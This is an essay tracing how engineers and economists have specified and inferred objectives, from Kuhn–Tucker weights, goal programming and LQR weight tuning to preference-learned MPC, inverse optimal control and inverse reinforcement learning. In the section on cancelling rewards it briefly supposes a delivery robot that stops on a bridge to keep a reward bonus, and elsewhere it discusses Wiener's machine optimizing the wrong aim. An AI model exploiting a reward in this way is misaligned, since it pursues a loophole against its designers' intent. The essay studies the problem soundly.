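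The plan *x* = 1 is an exception, because it would require the first objective to have no weight. Kuhn and Tucker did not consider it a "proper" solution. A small step *h* beyond it gains *h* on the first objective and loses only *h*² on the second, a trade most people would accept.

Kuhn and Tucker proved that, for concave objectives and constraints (roughly, those without increasing returns), a plan is a proper solution exactly when some set of positive weights makes it the best. They interpreted those weights as prices. A manager who picks a proper solution without stating any weights therefore still chooses as if certain prices were right.

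The theorem also lets an analyst search for efficient options by varying the weights, optimizing the weighted sum each time and collecting the answers. But this can miss efficient options when the theorem's conditions fail, as they often do when there are only a few options. Suppose the hospital planners find a fourth site by a canal, with an average journey of 18 minutes and a cost of $215 million. It is cheaper than the ring road and closer than the valley, so it is efficient. But it beats the ring road only if the planners value a minute at less than $2.5 million, and beats the valley only if they value a minute at more than $7.5 million, so no weight makes it the best site.

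The constraint method can find it. The analyst optimizes one objective and sets limits on the others, as RAND's analysts did when they fixed a budget and maximized damage. With a limit of $215 million, the canal site has the shortest journey. By varying the limit, the planners can find all four sites and see what each extra minute saved would cost.

In control engineering, Lotfi Zadeh argued for using several criteria when his colleagues usually judged a system by one number, such as its average squared error. His editorial "What Is Optimal?" appeared in an information theory journal in March 1958. Systems, Man & Cybernetics (2015) quotes his complaint that engineers were beginning "to make a fetish of optimality" and to put too much confidence in any system that was optimal by definition. He objected that choosing one performance criterion leaves out the others that matter. He thought a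 list of criteria might suit the problem better but would be harder to handle.

Zadeh returned to the subject in a 1963 paper on control. In IEEE Systems, Man and Cybernetics Magazine's *Remembering Lotfi Zadeh* (2018), the engineer Bart Kosko recalls that Zadeh rejected the assumption that a single number can measure a system's performance. Zadeh replaced the complete ranking of systems with a partial one, in which some pairs of systems can't be ranked against each other. Kosko credits the paper with starting a line of work on Pareto methods. Control engineers usually do minimize a cost function, as Russell says, but Zadeh, a leading control theorist, had criticized that practice in one of the field's main journals 56 years before *Human Compatible*.

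A partial ranking usually leaves many options, and somebody still has to choose among them. Marler and Arora (2004), in *Survey of multi-objective optimization methods for engineering*, sort the methods by whether people state their preferences before the calculation, after it or not at all. In goal programming, they state them before. Analysts who generate efficient plans first do so "in hopes that one of them will be optimal for the decision-maker" (Kornbluth and Steuer, 1981). A large problem may have far too many efficient plans for anyone to inspect.

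### Dominated answers and ranked goals

Specialists in Pareto methods became the main critics of goal programming. Their chief objection was that it can recommend a plan when a clearly better one is available. Suppose the factory's managers lower their profit target to 60 and keep the pollution limit of 30. Engineers propose two designs that each emit 25 units, but one earns 70 and the other earns 90. Both designs meet both targets, so both have a total deviation of zero. The program may therefore return either one, even though the second dominates the first because it earns more and pollutes no more.

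Simon's defense of the house seller does not apply to the managers, who can compare both designs. The seller could not compare $16,000 with $25,000 because the second offer had not yet arrived.

More ambitious targets do not always remove the problem. Ogryczak and Lahoda (1992), in *Aspiration/Reservation-Based Decision Support*, give an example with two costs to minimize and targets of 0 and 3. The first cost cannot go below 1, so no plan meets both targets. The program may still return costs of 1 and 3 when 1 and 2 are possible, because beating the second target does not improve a plan's score.

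The simplest repair adds a final step that maximizes the welcome deviations among the tied plans. It picks the design earning 90. Ogryczak and Lahoda favored the reference point method, which Andrzej Wierzbicki had developed at an international research institute in Austria. This method counts any amount by which a plan beats a target as a negative deviation. It first minimizes the largest deviation and then, among ties, the sum of the deviations. With equal weights, the design earning 70 has deviations of −10 for profit and −5 for pollution, and the design earning 90 has −30 and −5. The largest deviation is −5 for both, so the method picks the design earning 90, which has the lower sum (−35 compared with −15). Ogryczak and Lahoda proved that this procedure always gives an efficient plan, whatever the targets, as long as the weights are positive.

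The drawback of the repair is that a target no longer marks the point at which a planner stops wanting more. That matters if the managers chose a profit of 60 because they did not trust the formula beyond it. The design earning 90 dominates the other design only on the two listed attributes, and it may earn the extra 20 by cutting something that nobody listed. González-Pachón and Romero call the criticism about efficiency "a mountain out of a molehill", because the repairs are easy. They add that it may be sensible to disregard efficiency in engineering design, where efficient solutions can be very unstable.

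Critics also objected to the targets and weights. González-Pachón and Romero concede that many people are unable or unwilling to name a precise target for every attribute. The standard model also assumes that every unit of shortfall matters equally, although a small miss may be harmless and a large one disastrous. Analysts can relax these assumptions by replacing targets with intervals and letting the penalty rate change with the size of the shortfall, but the managers must then supply more numbers. Analysts can at least vary the weights to see whether a disagreement about them would change the answer.

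Strict ranking needs no weights between ranks because it rules out trade-offs between them. If profit ranks first with a target of 120, a plan earning 120 and emitting 500 units of pollution beats one earning 119 and emitting 5. Charnes and Cooper intended this, and defined each higher rank's weight as so large that no multiple of a lower rank's weight could equal it. González-Pachón and Romero defend such rankings for people who would refuse every trade, and attribute the other cases to careless use.

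Careless use was common. Once the higher-ranked goals leave only one possible plan, the remaining goals have no effect. If the managers demand a profit of exactly 120, then *x* must be 40 and the pollution goal cannot change the plan. González-Pachón and Romero report a 1989 survey of more than twenty published applications. In all but one, at least one rank had no effect, and more than a quarter of all the goals were redundant. The managers may have believed that a goal was influencing the plan when it was not. Ranking is also fragile, because the second goal matters only among plans that tie on the first. If a new measurement breaks the tie even slightly, the answer may change completely.

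### Doubt about the goal, or another formula

Once someone fixes the targets and weights, a goal program works as an ordinary objective function, giving every plan a score for a computer to minimize. González-Pachón and Romero point out that the weighted version amounts to maximizing a utility function that adds up a separate contribution from each attribute. Strict ranking of the goals does not correspond to a continuous utility function, but it orders plans just as definitely. From 1978 onward, analysts also used fuzzy targets, based on Zadeh's theory of sets with blurred edges, in which a profit of 110 might partly meet a target of about 120. Someone still has to draw the curve showing how fully each profit meets the target, and the computer treats that curve as given.

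Uncertainty about the objective is easier to see in what people do between calculations. Simon's seller revises her price as she learns, and a manager who dislikes the program's answer can change the targets and run it again. Ogryczak and Lahoda considered it a major advantage of this kind of goal programming that managers don't need consistent preferences from the start. Such revision answers Russell's broad charge but not his narrower one, because the program learns nothing about what the manager wants while it runs.

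A set of efficient plans leaves the weights open, so it comes closer to representing doubt mathematically. Fonseca and Fleming (1993) recommended treating a problem as multi-objective when the utility function is not well known beforehand. Zeleny instead sees the field as resting on a different concept of optimality, in which several criteria define what is best. The weights may exist but be unknown on Fonseca and Fleming's view, whereas Zeleny's does not require them to exist. Zeleny's view therefore fits the hospital chair who has never decided how to trade quiet wards against bus routes. Both views use the same calculation. It assigns no probabilities to the possible weights, so an analyst cannot use it to judge whether asking her another question would be worth the effort.

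These methods do not protect against an incomplete list of objectives. If journey time and cost are the only objectives, a hospital without beds dominates the same hospital with beds, because it takes as long to reach and costs less. A Pareto analysis will therefore discard the one with beds.

Simon's rule offers some protection, though he did not propose it for this purpose. A board that accepts the first design under $220 million with an average journey of 16 minutes has no reason to keep cutting costs until the hospital has no beds. How much this helps depends on where the designs come from. Architects will include beds even if no target requires them, but a linear programming algorithm moves from corner to corner of the set of feasible plans, so it is likely to return an extreme plan even when many moderate ones would meet every target.

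## Cost weights as adjustable settings in optimal control, from the 1960s

A manager who disliked a goal program's answer could change the weights and run it again. Control engineers worked the same way from the early 1960s, and some wrote that the weights were settings to adjust until the system behaved well. Their main tool was the linear-quadratic regulator, which Rudolf Kalman put into its modern form in 1960.

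### The linear-quadratic regulator

A regulator holds a system at a desired state, such as an aircraft at a set altitude. Engineers describe the system by a list of deviations from that state, *x*, and act on it through a list of controls, *u*, such as the angles of the control surfaces. The system is linear if its rate of change is a weighted sum of the two:

*x*′ = *Ax* + *Bu*.

The cost adds up squared deviations and squared control effort over time:

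*J* = ∫ (*x*ᵀ*Qx* + *u*ᵀ*Ru*) d*t*.

The matrices *Q* and *R* hold the weights. In the simplest case, each weight multiplies the square of one deviation or one control. Kalman showed that, under mild conditions, the lowest cost comes from a control law (a rule that turns the measured state of a system into a control action) of the form *u* = −*Kx*. The gain *K* is *R*⁻¹*B*ᵀ*P*, where *P* solves an equation named after the mathematician Riccati:

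*A*ᵀ*P* + *PA* − *PBR*⁻¹*B*ᵀ*P* + *Q* = 0.

A computer can find *K* from the four matrices. The engineer can measure *A* and *B*, which describe the aircraft, but has to choose *Q* and *R*.

Take a system with one deviation and one control, *x*′ = *x* + *u*. Without control, a deviation grows about 2.7-fold every second. With *u* = −*Kx* the equation becomes *x*′ = −(*K* − 1)*x*, so the deviation dies away if *K* is greater than 1. Starting from *x* = 1, the total cost is

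(*Q* + *RK*²) / (2(*K* − 1)).

Setting the derivative with respect to *K* to zero gives *K*² − 2*K* − *Q*/*R* = 0, and therefore

*K* = 1 + √(1 + *Q*/*R*).

| *Q*/*R* | Gain *K* | Closed-loop pole | Seconds to halve a deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | −2 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 4 | −3 | 0.23 |
| 24 | 6 | −5 | 0.14 |

The closed-loop pole is −(*K* − 1), and the further it lies below zero, the faster the deviation shrinks. A faster response takes more effort, and the first push is twice as hard when *Q*/*R* is 24 as when it is 3. Each gain is optimal for its own ratio, so optimality alone does not determine which to use. The engineer looks at the response and changes *Q*/*R* if it is too sluggish or too violent.

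Only the ratio of the two weights matters here, because doubling both doubles every cost and leaves the best gain unchanged. The same holds for larger controllers, so *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) fixes one weight and searches automatically for good values of the others.

### Judgment as the real criterion

In 1963 Kalman and a colleague finished a computer program for NASA that computed an optimal control law from a set of weights. *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems* (Obermayer and Muckler, 1965), also written for NASA, reported that designers using such programs tried one performance index (the cost to minimize) after another until they judged the result good. It quotes two aerospace engineers, Reynolds and Rynaski, who had admitted in 1963 that they chose the index's weights partly to represent what they wanted to minimize on physical grounds and partly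 as something to vary by cut-and-try. "The real criterion of performance," they wrote, "is judgment applied during the 'cut-and-try' procedure."

Obermayer and Muckler considered the choice of index "arbitrary and subjective". Optimal control theory required engineers to define good performance mathematically, which they thought engineers could do only imperfectly. They also cited Zadeh's objection to judging a system by one number. They doubted that finding the best control law in such a narrow sense was worth much effort, and noted that Kalman himself had pointed out these objections in 1964. They proposed instead to start from a control law and ask what it optimizes.

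Most engineers kept the method and relied on their judgment. Bernhard and Deschamps (2017), in *Kalman on dynamics and control*, call the procedure "quadratic synthesis" and credit it with making Kalman's theory popular. They describe it as the main tool for designing the control systems of the Apollo moon program. Engineers liked it because weights are easier to adjust than gains. The rigid-body motion of a landing airplane alone takes 12 state variables, so with four controls *K* has 48 entries, and few people could guess the effect of changing one. An engineer can set *Q* and *R* with 16 weights, and knows roughly what to expect from raising the weight on altitude error.

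The engineer still needs somewhere to start. João Hespanha, in a textbook on linear systems, suggests Bryson's rule as a simple first choice. For each deviation and each control, the engineer decides on the largest acceptable value and sets

weight = 1 / (largest acceptable value)².

This starts from acceptable limits, as Simon's satisficing does, but turns them into weights on quantities to minimize, so the regulator can exceed them. Suppose that in the system above the largest acceptable deviation is 1 and the largest acceptable control is 3. Then *Q* = 1 and *R* = 1/9, which gives *Q*/*R* = 9 and *K* = 1 + √10, or about 4.16. At a deviation of 1, the regulator would apply a control of about 4.16, which is over the limit of 3. The engineer has to lower *Q*/*R* to 3 to bring that control down to the limit.

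Economists adopted the procedure too. Bernhard and Deschamps cite a 1990 book that applied it to a model of the Italian economy with 20 state variables and three or four policy instruments. They observe that macroeconomists care much more about finding policies whose results look satisfactory than about minimizing any particular index.

This record fits badly with Russell's picture of an objective that arrives from outside. The engineers wrote the objective themselves, knew that it was a stand-in, and rewrote it when they disliked the results. His narrower point about the machine in operation still holds. The finished regulator multiplies *x* by a constant *K*, and nothing in it represents the engineer's doubts about *Q* and *R*. AI researchers later proposed machines that would treat a stated reward as evidence of what its designer intended. But the regulator doesn't contain *Q* and *R*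 either, and it does no optimizing of its own, so it cannot find a harmful way to lower the cost during operation.

### What the cost left out

An engineer can also think a design is good because the test doesn't reveal the fault. The regulator tolerates model errors well if it can measure the whole state. In the example, *K* is always greater than 2 and stability requires only a gain above 1, so the system stays stable if the actuator has at least half its expected strength, with no upper limit. This tolerance extends to systems with many variables. In their lecture *Control System Design*, where they put the word "optimal" in quotation marks, Bernhardsson and Åström list it among the reasons for the method's popularity.

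Engineers can rarely measure the whole state, so they estimate it from noisy measurements with a Kalman filter and apply the gain to the estimate. This controller minimizes the expected cost if the model of the system and the noise is right. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that there is no amount of model error, however small, that every such controller is certain to tolerate.

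Doyle, then working for Honeywell, proved this with a system of two state variables. Let *q* be the weight on error, σ the strength of the noise disturbing the system, and *m* the actuator's true strength as a multiple of its strength in the model. The controlled system is unstable if *m* exceeds

1 + 1/(*df*), where *d* = 2 + √(4 + σ) and *f* = 2 + √(4 + *q*).

If *q* and σ are both 60, then *d* and *f* are both 10, and an actuator slightly more than 1 percent too strong makes the system unstable. Since *d* and *f* are always greater than 4, the tolerance for excess actuator strength never reaches 7 percent, and raising the weight on error reduces it further. Doyle remarked that control "folklore" had often recommended such adjustments to make a system less sensitive. An engineer who followed that advice and tested each design only on the model would have seen responses get faster as the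 design became more fragile.

The case resembles Russell's omitted variables, because the cost function did not include tolerance of errors in the model, and the optimal design in Doyle's example has almost none. Doyle told designers to check the margins of each design, and suggested adding fictitious noise when designing the filter. A more general answer was robust control, particularly the H-infinity method that George Zames began in 1981. Bernhard and Deschamps describe it as a minimax treatment of uncertainty that uses no probabilities. The designer limits the effect of the worst disturbance of a given size, whereas the older method minimizes the average cost under one model of the noise. This addresses uncertainty about the system, but uncertainty about the objective remains because the designer must still decide which errors count and how much.

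### Tuning since 2025

Many engineers now use model predictive control (MPC). At each time step, a computer uses a model of the system to plan a short way ahead, choosing the lowest-cost actions that satisfy the constraints. It carries out the first action, then plans again. Unlike Kalman's regulator, an MPC controller therefore keeps its cost function and minimizes it while running.

Choosing the weights is still laborious. *A Modular Residual Learning Framework to Enhance Model-Based Approach for Robust Locomotion* (2025), a paper on walking robots, says that engineers often pick them empirically, and compares the work to designing rewards in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. Computers can take over the search if someone supplies a way to score each trial. *TurboMPC* (2026) describes a system for racing cars that tested about 150 sets of weights an hour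 in simulation. The real car drove significantly faster with the best set than with weights tuned by hand. The hand-tuned controller had braked at every turn, even when the car could have gone faster, while the new one drove closer to the limits of handling. This was an improvement for racing, but the extra braking might have been worth keeping on a public road. Automatic search replaces the engineer's judgment of each trial with a scoring formula, which someone also has to get right.

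If nobody can write that formula, a person can compare results instead. Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, assume that an expert can say which of two trajectories is better without being able to explain why. They give each trajectory *T* a cost σ(*T*) with adjustable weights, and model the probability that the expert prefers *T*₁ to *T*₂ as

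1 / (1 + exp(σ(*T*₁) − σ(*T*₂))).

A standard fitting procedure finds the weights that best predict the expert's answers, and σ then becomes the controller's cost function.

They tested the method in simulation on three masses joined by springs, with formulas standing in for the expert. In one test the formula was itself a weighted sum of squares. By that formula, a controller with random weights did 83 percent worse than one with the true weights. With weights learned from 20 comparisons the gap was 36 percent, and with 1,000 it was 1.3 percent. The learned weights did not necessarily resemble the true ones, even when the controller performed almost as well.

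In another test, the researchers removed the limits on force, and the simulated expert preferred whichever trajectory settled sooner, using peak force only to break ties. With 1,000 comparisons, the median settling time fell from 10 steps to 8, but the average peak force rose from 0.52 to 2.38. When they dropped the tie-breaker, settling took 5 steps and the peak force reached 6.38, about twelve times that of the random controllers. Krupa and colleagues expected this trade-off, but it would be a problem for an engineer who cared about motor wear and had forgotten to mention it. They also warn that their method does not guarantee a stable system for cost functions in general.

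*Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) points out that tuning by preference may require many experiments with a person present. In *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences*, El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of comparisons by choosing which pairs of trajectories to show the expert. One of their methods favors pairs for which the predicted probability of preferring either trajectory is near one half, and whose trajectories differ from each other and from earlier pairs. A controller trained with this method on 40 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 300, and the simulated expert preferred its result from 101 of 200 starting points. Uncertainty about the objective enters the mathematics during training, when it helps determine the next question, but the trained controller minimizes a single fitted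 cost.

Other recent designs let people change the objective while the machine is running. *Human-in-the-loop* (2025) describes a controller that adjusts to a stream of preferences and was tested in simulation on keeping people at a comfortable temperature. In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a language model converts a user's request into weights from 0 to 10 for a self-driving car. The model is instructed to explain each change in simple terms without mentioning weights or costs, so the user must judge the new setting by that explanation and the ride. These designs partly do what Russell asked for, since the machine receives information about preferences at run-time, but they came several years after his book.

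All the methods that learn from comparisons assume that the person comparing already has a preference. Krupa and colleagues suppose that the expert applies an underlying preference function, "consciously or unconsciously". *Inverse Optimality for Fair Digital Twins* (2025) includes an error term to allow for occasional inconsistencies in people's answers. If someone's answers conflict because they have not yet formed a preference, these methods will still fit a cost function to the answers.

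### Time to see and time to stop

Norbert Wiener, a founder of this field, gave the best-known warning about badly chosen objectives. Kalman traced the modern form of the quadratic regulator problem to work by Wiener and a colleague in about 1943. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in the same year as Kalman's main papers, contains the warning that Russell quotes about the purpose people put into a machine. The warning applies only when the machine acts so fast and so irrevocably that people lack the information to step in before it has finished.

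Wiener explained the condition in terms of feedback. An operator who can switch a machine off also needs to know when to do so. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. In his industrial example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. In his military example, a machine learns strategy from a war game whose rules for victory differ from the country's actual aims, and it may win on points even if the country does not survive. Nobody could correct the machine by experience, because enough real wars to learn from would probably have wiped out humanity.

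Cut-and-try weighting worked because the engineers, unlike the factory owner, could run each design on a model first, see the whole response within minutes, recognize a bad one, and change the weights before anyone flew the aircraft. A bad response on the model did no damage, and a poor first objective wasted only an afternoon.

The conditions are harder to meet elsewhere. An economist can try a hundred sets of weights on a model of Italy's economy but not on the economy itself, and will not see any harm that the model leaves out. Similarly, an expert who compares trajectories can judge only what the trajectories show. In the settling-time test of Krupa and colleagues, each training trajectory lasted 15 steps, which is long enough to show whether three masses on springs have come to rest. But a comparison of two bottle factories over their first 15 days would probably favor the one that made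 more bottles, even if it did more harm later.

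## Recovering the objective from behaviour: inverse optimal control from 1964

Engineers who tuned cost weights by trial and error began with an objective and computed the control law that followed from it. Inverse optimal control begins with a control law and finds the objectives that would make it optimal. At RAND, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) solved some simple cases in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*. A year later, Kalman fully analysed a broader class.

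### Kalman's problem

In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) asked which performance indices make a given control law optimal. He assumed that the system and the control law are linear and do not change over time, that the controller can measure every state variable, that the performance index is quadratic with constant weights, and that there is only one control input.

Kalman was curious about control laws, not their designers' motives. Obermayer and Muckler quote his hope that "we might thereby discover general properties shared by all optimal control laws". Anders Lindquist, who worked under Kalman in the 1970s, remembers him as an engineer by training who wanted people to see him as a mathematician (Lindquist 2017, *Kalman's Influence on My Scientific Work*).

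Take again the system *x*′ = *x* + *u* with the control law *u* = −*Kx*, and set the weight on control effort, *R*, to 1. The best gain satisfies *K*² − 2*K* − *Q* = 0, so an observer who knows the gain can solve for the weight on deviation:

*Q* = *K*² − 2*K*.

The gain depends only on the ratio of the two weights, so *R* can be set to 1 by convention. A gain of 3 then implies *Q* = 3.

If the gain is 1.5, the system is stable and a deviation halves about every 1.4 seconds. But the formula gives *Q* = −0.75, a cost that falls as the deviation grows. No weight of zero or more can produce this gain, because such weights give a regulator gain, 1 + √(1 + *Q*), of at least 2. Even with the negative weight, the gain of 1.5 is best only among control laws that bring the system to rest. Without that condition, a controller could lower the cost without limit by doing nothing and letting the deviation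 grow.

Kalman found a test for optimality that does not require anyone to name a cost. Imagine cutting the feedback loop where the control enters the system, feeding in a sine wave, and watching what comes back around the loop. The return difference is the signal that went in minus the signal that came back, as a multiple of the signal that went in. Kalman proved that a stable control law is optimal if and only if the size of the return difference is at least one at every frequency. In the example, its square at frequency ω is

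(ω² + (*K* − 1)²) / (ω² + 1).

With a gain of 3, this is 4 at zero frequency and falls toward 1 as the frequency rises. With a gain of 1.5, it starts at 0.25 and stays below 1. Engineers had long used feedback to reduce the effect of variations in a system's components, which it does at frequencies where the return difference is greater than 1. So Kalman had found the kind of general property he was looking for.

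### Reading the goals of human operators

In 1965, Obermayer and Muckler used the method to try to learn what a person steering a machine is trying to achieve. Many engineers believed that skilled operators optimize something. Two of them had written in 1957 that the operator optimizes "to some internal criterion", though they would find it hard to specify. If they were right, the operator's gains should reveal the criterion.

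Obermayer and Muckler used equations that other researchers had fitted to people's behaviour in tracking tasks, mainly from a 1957 Air Force report and a 1963 NASA study, and ran no new experiments. In these tasks, a person watches an error on a display and moves a control to cancel it. Most conditions had data from a single subject.

To apply Kalman's mathematics, they assumed that the operator minimized a quadratic cost and reacted only to the present error. They ignored the operator's reaction delay because the theory could not handle it. They also left out cross terms, which weight the product of two state variables. With three state variables there are six weights on the state but only three gains, so the gains cannot determine all six.

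A cart on a track shows why cross terms are a problem. Let *x*₁ be its position and *x*₂ its velocity, and add *c* × *x*₁*x*₂ to the cost rate. Because velocity is the rate of change of position, the extra term adds up to −*cx*₁(0)²/2 over a run that ends with the cart at zero, where *x*₁(0) is the starting position. This total is the same for every control law that brings the cart to rest at zero, so *c* cannot be inferred from the cart's behaviour.

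The simplest data came from people whose control moved the display directly. For them, the inferred weight is *K*(*K* + 2*a*), where *a* is the operator's bandwidth, a measure of how fast a signal the person can follow, and *K* is the operator's gain multiplied by that bandwidth. Earlier researchers had noticed that this product stayed roughly constant across various signals, and Obermayer and Muckler took that as an encouraging sign that people kept the same objective. The evidence is weak because *K* and *a* are both positive, so the formula would have given a sensible positive weight for any operator, including one who was not optimizing.

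The results were worse when the control moved the display through a machine with dynamics of its own. In all eight cases taken from the 1963 study, the weight on the third state variable, the acceleration of the error, was negative, which taken literally would mean that the operators preferred more acceleration. The weight on the error itself ranged from 64 to 5,346, which would mean that they differed greatly in how much they valued accuracy.

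Obermayer and Muckler suggested several other explanations. The operators might have been minimizing something that is not quadratic, such as the absolute size of the error. They might have estimated the acceleration without responding to it directly, or responded too weakly for the measurements to show it. In one case, Obermayer and Muckler added a moderate response to the missing variable, and the negative weight disappeared.

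Their numbers support the explanation about the missing response. In each of the eight cases, the third weight is minus twice the fitted gain on the error's rate of change, which follows algebraically whenever the fitted equations contain no response to acceleration. The negative sign therefore came from the form of the equations and is not evidence of what the operators wanted.

The subjects may also have had different goals. Experimenters' instructions implied only "some vague minimization of error", and Obermayer and Muckler complained that people were doing different tasks "at their own whimsy". They described an earlier study in which a subject in a simulated F-80 jet chased another aircraft. His use of the ailerons, which roll the aircraft, was much further from optimal than the other tracking records in that study. He had been controlling roll loosely so that he could concentrate on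 pitch, which would have looked like poor skill to anyone who had only the aileron record.

### Every linear control law is optimal for something

Obermayer and Muckler knew that any behavior, even that of an unstable system, is optimal under some objective. They therefore excluded objectives that all control engineers would consider "undesirable or impractical".

Kreindler and Jameson (1972), in *Optimality of linear control systems*, proved how little is left without such restrictions. They allowed the cost to include a product of the state and the control, and showed that every linear control law that acts on the current state is then optimal for some quadratic index. For the gain of 1.5, which fails Kalman's test, one such cost rate is

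(*u* + 1.5*x*)² = *u*² + 3*xu* + 2.25*x*².

This is zero when *u* = −1.5*x* and positive otherwise, so no control law can do better. The same construction works for *u* = −0.5*x*, which lets the deviation grow forever, because the construction penalizes the controller for departing from the observed behavior. Kreindler and Jameson showed that the result extends to sufficiently smooth linear controllers with internal dynamics if the index may also include derivatives of the control.

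Calling a linear control law optimal is therefore informative only if the observer has restricted the possible objectives. Kalman's test could reject the gain of 1.5 because he did not allow a product of state and control in the objective. By 1972, control theorists had formulated the problem of inferring a hidden objective, applied it to people and proved that behavior alone does not determine the objective. They had not built a machine that acted on the objective it inferred.

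### From control laws to rewards

Russell raised the problem in AI in 1998, under the name inverse reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy, AI's term for a control law, that maximizes a reward. The inverse problem is to infer the reward from a known policy. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) begins by characterizing all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Kalman had asked the same question in 1964, using the vocabulary of control theory.

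Their setting was more general than Kalman's. The system could move between states by chance, and with a finite number of states the reward could take any value in each, so neither the dynamics nor the reward had to fit a linear or quadratic formula. One of their algorithms needed only a finite set of observed trajectories, whereas Kalman assumed that the whole control law was known.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes the two motives they gave. They hoped to model how people and animals learn, which is close to what Obermayer and Muckler had wanted. They also wanted a reward function for building "an intelligent agent that can behave successfully in a particular domain". This second use makes the inferred objective an input to another machine, and Russell's assistance games later developed from that idea.

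The connection to control theory later became less clear. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes inverse optimal control as learning the function that maps an agent's states to its actions. In Kalman's problem, that function is given, and the task is to find the objective.

The key difficulty for Ng and Russell was what they called degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions fits the same policy. In the extreme case, the reward is zero everywhere, so every policy is optimal, including the observed one. Kalman's version excludes this case because control effort always has a positive cost.

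Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed policy outperforms other policies by the largest margin. This rules out the zero reward, under which all policies do equally well, but the observed behavior is not evidence that the person's real reward has a large margin. Most researchers later switched to a model of noisy rationality, in which the probability that a person chooses an action rises exponentially with the action's value. Krupa and colleagues used a formula of this type.

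The choice among rewards matters less if the aim is only to copy the behavior. *Inverse optimal control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs* (2010) observes that many inverse reinforcement learning algorithms are meant to recover only the control law, not the reward. The control law alone is not enough for a machine that must act in new circumstances.

### Rewards that cancel out

Suppose a driver's reward includes 5 points for reaching a bridge and a 5-point penalty for leaving it. The two cancel on every trip across the bridge, so the driver takes the same routes with or without them, and an observer cannot tell whether they are part of the reward. But if a delivery robot uses this reward in a town where trips may end on the bridge, it can stop there and keep the 5 points.

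The general form of this ambiguity is potential shaping, which assigns each state a number, called its potential, and adds to the reward the next state's potential minus the current state's. The cart's cross term works the same way because its total depends only on where the cart starts and ends. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that the behavior of a noisily rational expert in a fixed environment identifies the reward only up to such a potential. It traces the theorem both to a 2002 econometrics paper and to machine learning.

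Econometricians had met the problem in dynamic discrete choice models, which they use to estimate people's preferences from sequences of choices. These economists treated the objective as the unknown, which complicates Russell's description of economics as a field that optimizes a given objective. The usual remedy in both fields is to normalize the reward, for example by fixing its value for one action. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that this picks one reward from the set that fits the observed behaviour. Setting *R* to 1 is the same sort of convention.

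Recent work has mostly described the ambiguity more precisely. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theorem to continuous states and actions, and adds that rewards in cases the expert never encounters can take any value. Observers can reduce the ambiguity by watching the same expert in environments that work differently, or by assuming more about the reward. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors* (2025), for example, favors rewards with a simple structure.

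### When the observer does not know how rational the person is

All these methods assume a known link between reward and behaviour, whether perfect optimization or a particular kind of noise. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward and a "planner", a function that turns any reward into a policy. The observer sees only the policy and has to infer the reward and the planner.

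Any reward then fits any behavior. A pilot who keeps her aircraft level may want level flight and be good at it. She may want to crash and always choose the worst possible action for crashing. She may want nothing and fly from habit. Or she may value each movement of the controls for its own sake, with a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, which resembles the cost (*u* + 1.5*x*)². Observing more flights would not show which explanation is right, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer can already predict everything she does.

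Preferring the simplest explanation does not identify the pilot's objective. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the reward and the planner. Any such program can also produce the behavior with little extra code, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behavior alone. The explanations from habit and from valuing each movement add only a few instructions to that program, so they are close to the shortest possible. The explanation that the pilot wants to crash and always fails is about as simple as the explanation that the pilot wants to fly level, because they differ only by two minus signs.

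These results hold for programming languages that can briefly express the few operations involved. Armstrong and Mindermann also argued, without proof, that a realistic account of someone's aims and biases would be much longer, because it must specify how strong each bias is in each situation. If they are right, a preference for simplicity favours the wrong answers.

Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that inferring objectives from behavior requires "normative assumptions" about what people plausibly want and what counts as reasonable behavior. People must share such assumptions, since they often agree about one another's motives and mistakes. Obermayer and Muckler relied on one when they ruled out objectives that no control engineer would accept. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that inference can work well where the assumptions are sound, but observing behavior cannot establish that they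 are.

*From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a paper on confirmation bias in people who use AI systems, describes a narrower version of the problem. A passive observer cannot distinguish a biased user from an unbiased user in an environment with rescaled rewards. For example, someone who overreacts to good results may make the same choices as an unbiased person whose good results are larger.

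### People who are still learning, and machines that ask

Simon pointed out in 1955 that an organism learns how much it likes cheese by eating it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning their own preferences. One example is a viewer who tries several genres of film before discovering that she likes thrillers best.

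The first assumption is only that a viewer's average loss from not choosing the best genre shrinks toward zero. An observer can then do nearly as well as she does by predicting that her latest choice is her favorite. But for any method of estimating how much she likes each genre, there is some learner of this type for whom the average error never shrinks. If she settles on thrillers and watches nothing else, her choices do not show how much less she likes comedies.

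The results are better if her choices stay noisy in a known way while her estimates approach the truth. Suppose she eventually picks thrillers 73 percent of the time and comedies 27 percent. With the noise level set to one, the difference in reward is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an observer can recover the rewards from such frequencies, given a normalization. The frequency of her mistakes shows how much she prefers thrillers, whereas perfect choices would show only that she prefers them. The model still assumes that her true reward existed from the start, so it does not cover a taste for thrillers that she acquired by watching them.

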